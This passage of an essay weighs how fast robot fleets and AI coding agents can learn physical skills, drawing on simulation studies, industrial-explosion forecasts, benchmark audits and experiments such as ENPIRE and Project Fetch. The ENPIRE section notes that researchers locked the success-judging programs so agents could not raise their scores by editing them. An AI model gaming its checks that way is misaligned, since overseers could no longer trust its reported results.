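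Simulation can also replace some real trials. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI agents that write programs for robots, describes an agent that rebuilt each of five tasks in simulation from a single recording of the real robot, then wrote a program to perform it. Another model made the simulated images look like photographs. Policies trained on 100 of the resulting simulated episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 real trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on 100 episodes of human remote control. The simulated data cost about 100 dollars per task.

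A simulation still has to get the relevant facts right. 张 (2026) reports in *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley gave OpenAI's Astra model a video of a robot wiping ink off a metal bar with a sponge. In less than an hour, the AI built a simulation of the task, including how the sponge bends. It then wrote a control program that worked on the real robot. In one test, however, the robot knocked the bar over because the AI had misjudged its weight, an error that more simulated practice could not have revealed. After the researchers gave it a video of the failure, the AI corrected the simulation and the program.

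### Robots that build robots

The number of machines could grow too. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organization Forethought argued in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that AI could set off very rapid growth in physical production. They describe three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With existing physical technology, their number could double about once a year.
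3. Tiny machines build things at the scale of atoms and could copy themselves within days or weeks.

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for weekly doubling and the limits natural resources would set. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) uses data on American industry to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

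Deloitte expected the world's installed industrial robots to pass 5 million in 2025 and perhaps reach 5.5 million in 2026, growth of about 10% a year. At that rate, it would take another 55 years to reach a billion. If the number doubled every year, it would take less than eight.

These forecasts mainly concern the manufacturing limit, and they differ in what they require of robot learning. The first stage requires little, because people supply the dexterity. The second assumes that AI has already automated cognitive work, and Binder's estimate depends on a similar condition. That presumably includes controlling robots well enough to build and repair other robots. The fleets only partly support this, since packing the same phone with 98% success is useful factory work but far short of maintaining a whole factory. The third stage depends on a technology that doesn't exist yet, so the record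 of robot arms provides almost no evidence about it.

Companies can reduce the need for skilled robots by redesigning products and factories to suit the robots they have, as they already do for industrial arms that repeat programmed movements. The human workers of the first stage could also record their work, much as Generalist's gripper-wearers do, to provide training data for the second stage.

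If the number of robots doubled every year for seven years, there would be 128 times as many, and together they would meet rare situations about 128 times as often. But even a billion robots would have to wait for engineers or AI to train and check each new policy, which would limit how fast they learned.

### The case for caution

Amodei himself expects physical limits to matter. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which AI for Less Suffering quotes, he proposes considering the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much extra intelligence helps when other factors are limited. Two of his limits, the speed of the outside world and missing data, apply directly to robots. The world runs at its own speed, and many experiments have to be done in sequence because each builds on the last. When data is missing, more intelligence may not help.

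He still predicts that 50 to 100 years of progress in biology will take only 5 to 10 years, but he is very skeptical that 100 years' worth could happen in one. He assumes that the learner's limits will fall while some of the world's limits remain, at least at first. He also expects AI to find ways around some of them over time, for example by replacing slow animal experiments with faster laboratory methods. Critics think he underestimates AI's ability to do this, since it is hard to be confident that a bottleneck can't be avoided.

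The speed of the physical world limits many robot skills less than it limits biology. An experiment on mice can take months, whereas a grasp took Google's arms about 13 seconds in 2016, so one arm could make 10,000 attempts in a day and a half. Amodei's point applies much more strongly to skills whose results appear slowly, such as laying a road surface that has to survive ten winters.

His point about missing data resembles Brooks's objection that videos of hands don't record force. A very capable AI might infer some of the force from how an object bends, but it would probably have to touch an unfamiliar material to find out how slippery it is. It might need far fewer touches than today's robots, though.

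Robotics researchers instead emphasize the difficulty of finding out whether an attempt worked. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) compares robots with software agents that rewrite their own code. The software agents can test each change easily and usually restore an old version if it fails. A robot's trials take time and wear out its hardware, its sensors can miss the reason for a failure, and restoring its software won't repair a damaged object. The paper also cites earlier work in which data that robots collected on their own often brought modest gains that leveled off, and sometimes made the policy worse.

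Automatic judges are still unreliable. According to Li and colleagues' survey, the best of 13 general-purpose AI models tested on robot recordings had a balanced accuracy of 0.77, which is the average of its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures. If it is right 77% of the time in both cases, and a new policy succeeds in 20 of 100 attempts, it would accept about 15 of the successes and 18 of the failures. A robot that imitated the accepted attempts would copy more failures than successes.

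Simulated tests can also give wrong results. An audit of seven simulated robot benchmarks found 22 bugs, including a check that counted a bottle knocked off a table as placed in a bin. After the corrections, one method's success rate on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, moving it from last place to first. Anyone using the original score to decide what to develop next would have abandoned the best method.

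Unreliable judging of success is largely a limitation of the learner. If AI became better at recognizing success, this argument for caution would be much weaker, though wear and damage would remain.

### AI agents that train robots

In several experiments in 2026, researchers handed parts of their own work to AI. The most relevant to fleets is *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026), from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and Berkeley. The team set up eight stations, each with two robot arms, a computer and an AI agent that could write code. The tasks included pushing a T-shaped block into place, inserting pins into 4-millimeter holes and seating a graphics card in a computer.

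In the first of two phases, agents wrote programs to reset the scene and judge success, with help from people. For the judging program, people supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures and specified how accurate and fast it had to be. The researchers then locked both programs so that an agent couldn't raise its score by changing them.

In the second phase, the agents worked without human intervention. Each one read research papers, chose an idea, changed the training code, ran the robot and studied the results. The agents shared their code, so each could adopt improvements that others had found.

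Techzine's *AI agents take over robot training at Nvidia* gives the time for four agents on the block-pushing task, and Xiao and colleagues give the other two times. The last column is the time multiplied by the number of robots.

| Robots and agents | Time to reach the target | Robot-hours occupied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5 hours | 5 |
| 4 | About 3 hours | 12 |
| 8 | About 2 hours | 16 |

Eight robots were only 2.5 times as fast as one and used more than three times as many robot-hours. For pin insertion, the time fell from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. The robots often stood idle while the agents read logs, wrote code or waited for the language model, and robots in larger fleets were idle more because the agents spent more time reading each other's results. The amount of text the language models processed also grew faster than the number of robots. Faster AI could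 shorten these delays, since they come from the agents' thinking rather than the physical task.

ENPIRE automated labeling, resets and the choice of what to try, three of the jobs that had required people in the earlier fleets. According to Techzine, Jim Fan, Nvidia's director of AI, said researchers now mainly review what the agents produced overnight. But the two hours don't include the first phase, and people still chose the tasks and defined success.

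Xiao and colleagues reported a 99% success rate, but they allowed the robot up to eight retries. If the tries were independent, a policy that succeeded only 44% of the time would reach 99% over eight tries. Recovering from mistakes is useful in a factory, but the retries mean that the 99% can't be compared with the 96-robot fleet's 98.3%. The real world also remained harder than simulation. All three AI agents the researchers compared solved the block-pushing task in simulation, but two failed on the real robot.

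In another experiment, the agent wrote a robot's control programs without training a policy. Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025) divided eight employees, none of them robotics experts, into two teams that programmed robot dogs to fetch beach balls. The team with access to the company's Claude model took about half as long as the other. In *Project Fetch*, Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) repeated the test with a newer Claude model working alone. It completed four tasks in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, compared with 181 minutes for the team that had used Claude and 361 minutes for the other team, according to AI Beat (2026).

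That is a speed-up of about 19 times over the faster team, far more than ENPIRE gained from eight robots. Most of the time saved was presumably time people had spent working out how to connect to the robot and write the code. The robot dog itself didn't move 19 times as fast. It still failed to fetch the ball, as Backlist's *Anthropic’s Project Fetch* (2026) notes.

Other agents have improved on human work in smaller ways. Li and colleagues' survey describes RoboCoach, which rewrites the code used to train a policy. On four real tasks, its policies succeeded 68% of the time, compared with 51% for reference policies prepared with matched budgets. In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (2026), an agent ran training experiments for a simulated four-legged robot and spent much of its effort on troubleshooting, which also takes much of researchers' time.

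Ambi Robotics already uses the method from the sponge experiment commercially. Zhang reports that the company applied it to its parcel-sorting data and updated about 30% of its American robots. Tests showed that each robot could sort more than 15,000 extra parcels a year. At seven seconds per parcel, the rate implied by Ambi's earlier figures, that is about 29 hours of extra work, or a gain of a third of a percent for a robot that runs all year. This would be useful to a company with many robots, but it is hardly evidence of an explosion in physical skill.

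*Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) concludes that agents widen the search for better training methods, but people still set the research agenda. Much faster progress would require recursive self-improvement, in which a system gets better at improving itself and uses that ability to improve further. *Who Improves the Robot?* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found no physical system that had demonstrated this.

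There are early signs that agents can build on experience. In a simulated test that Luo and colleagues describe, GPT-6 Astra kept its code and notes between rounds of practice and succeeded in 15 of 36 later attempts. When the researchers withheld everything from earlier rounds, it succeeded in 3. This shows that the saved material helped with the tasks, but not that Astra became better at learning from new failures. To test that, researchers would have to give the experienced and inexperienced versions the same new problem and compare how much each improved.

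### Known tasks and unknown results

People hope advanced AI will develop new medicines, materials and machines as well as learn physical skills, but the fleets are a much weaker guide to that kind of research. The robots repeated tasks that people already knew how to do, and someone could tell within minutes whether an attempt had worked. Researchers, by contrast, often don't know whether the result they want is possible, and an unexpected measurement may be a discovery or the result of a faulty instrument.

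ENPIRE falls in between. Its agents didn't know in advance which training method would work, but they had a clear test of success. Their most valuable idea on pin insertion was a known technique, keeping the policy close to its demonstrations during practice, and it raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. The agents efficiently found what worked, but choosing among known methods for a fixed goal is easier than deciding which questions to study.

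The comparison could also make large fleets look less useful for research than they would be. Robots practicing the same task tend to repeat each other's mistakes, while laboratory robots can each test something different. If a company wants to screen 10,000 materials and each test takes a day, 100 robots need 100 days and 10,000 robots need one. But if researchers need ten month-long experiments, each designed from the result of the last, they will wait ten months with either fleet. A more capable AI could shorten that wait by choosing better experiments, so that fewer are needed, or by finding a faster way to measure the same thing.
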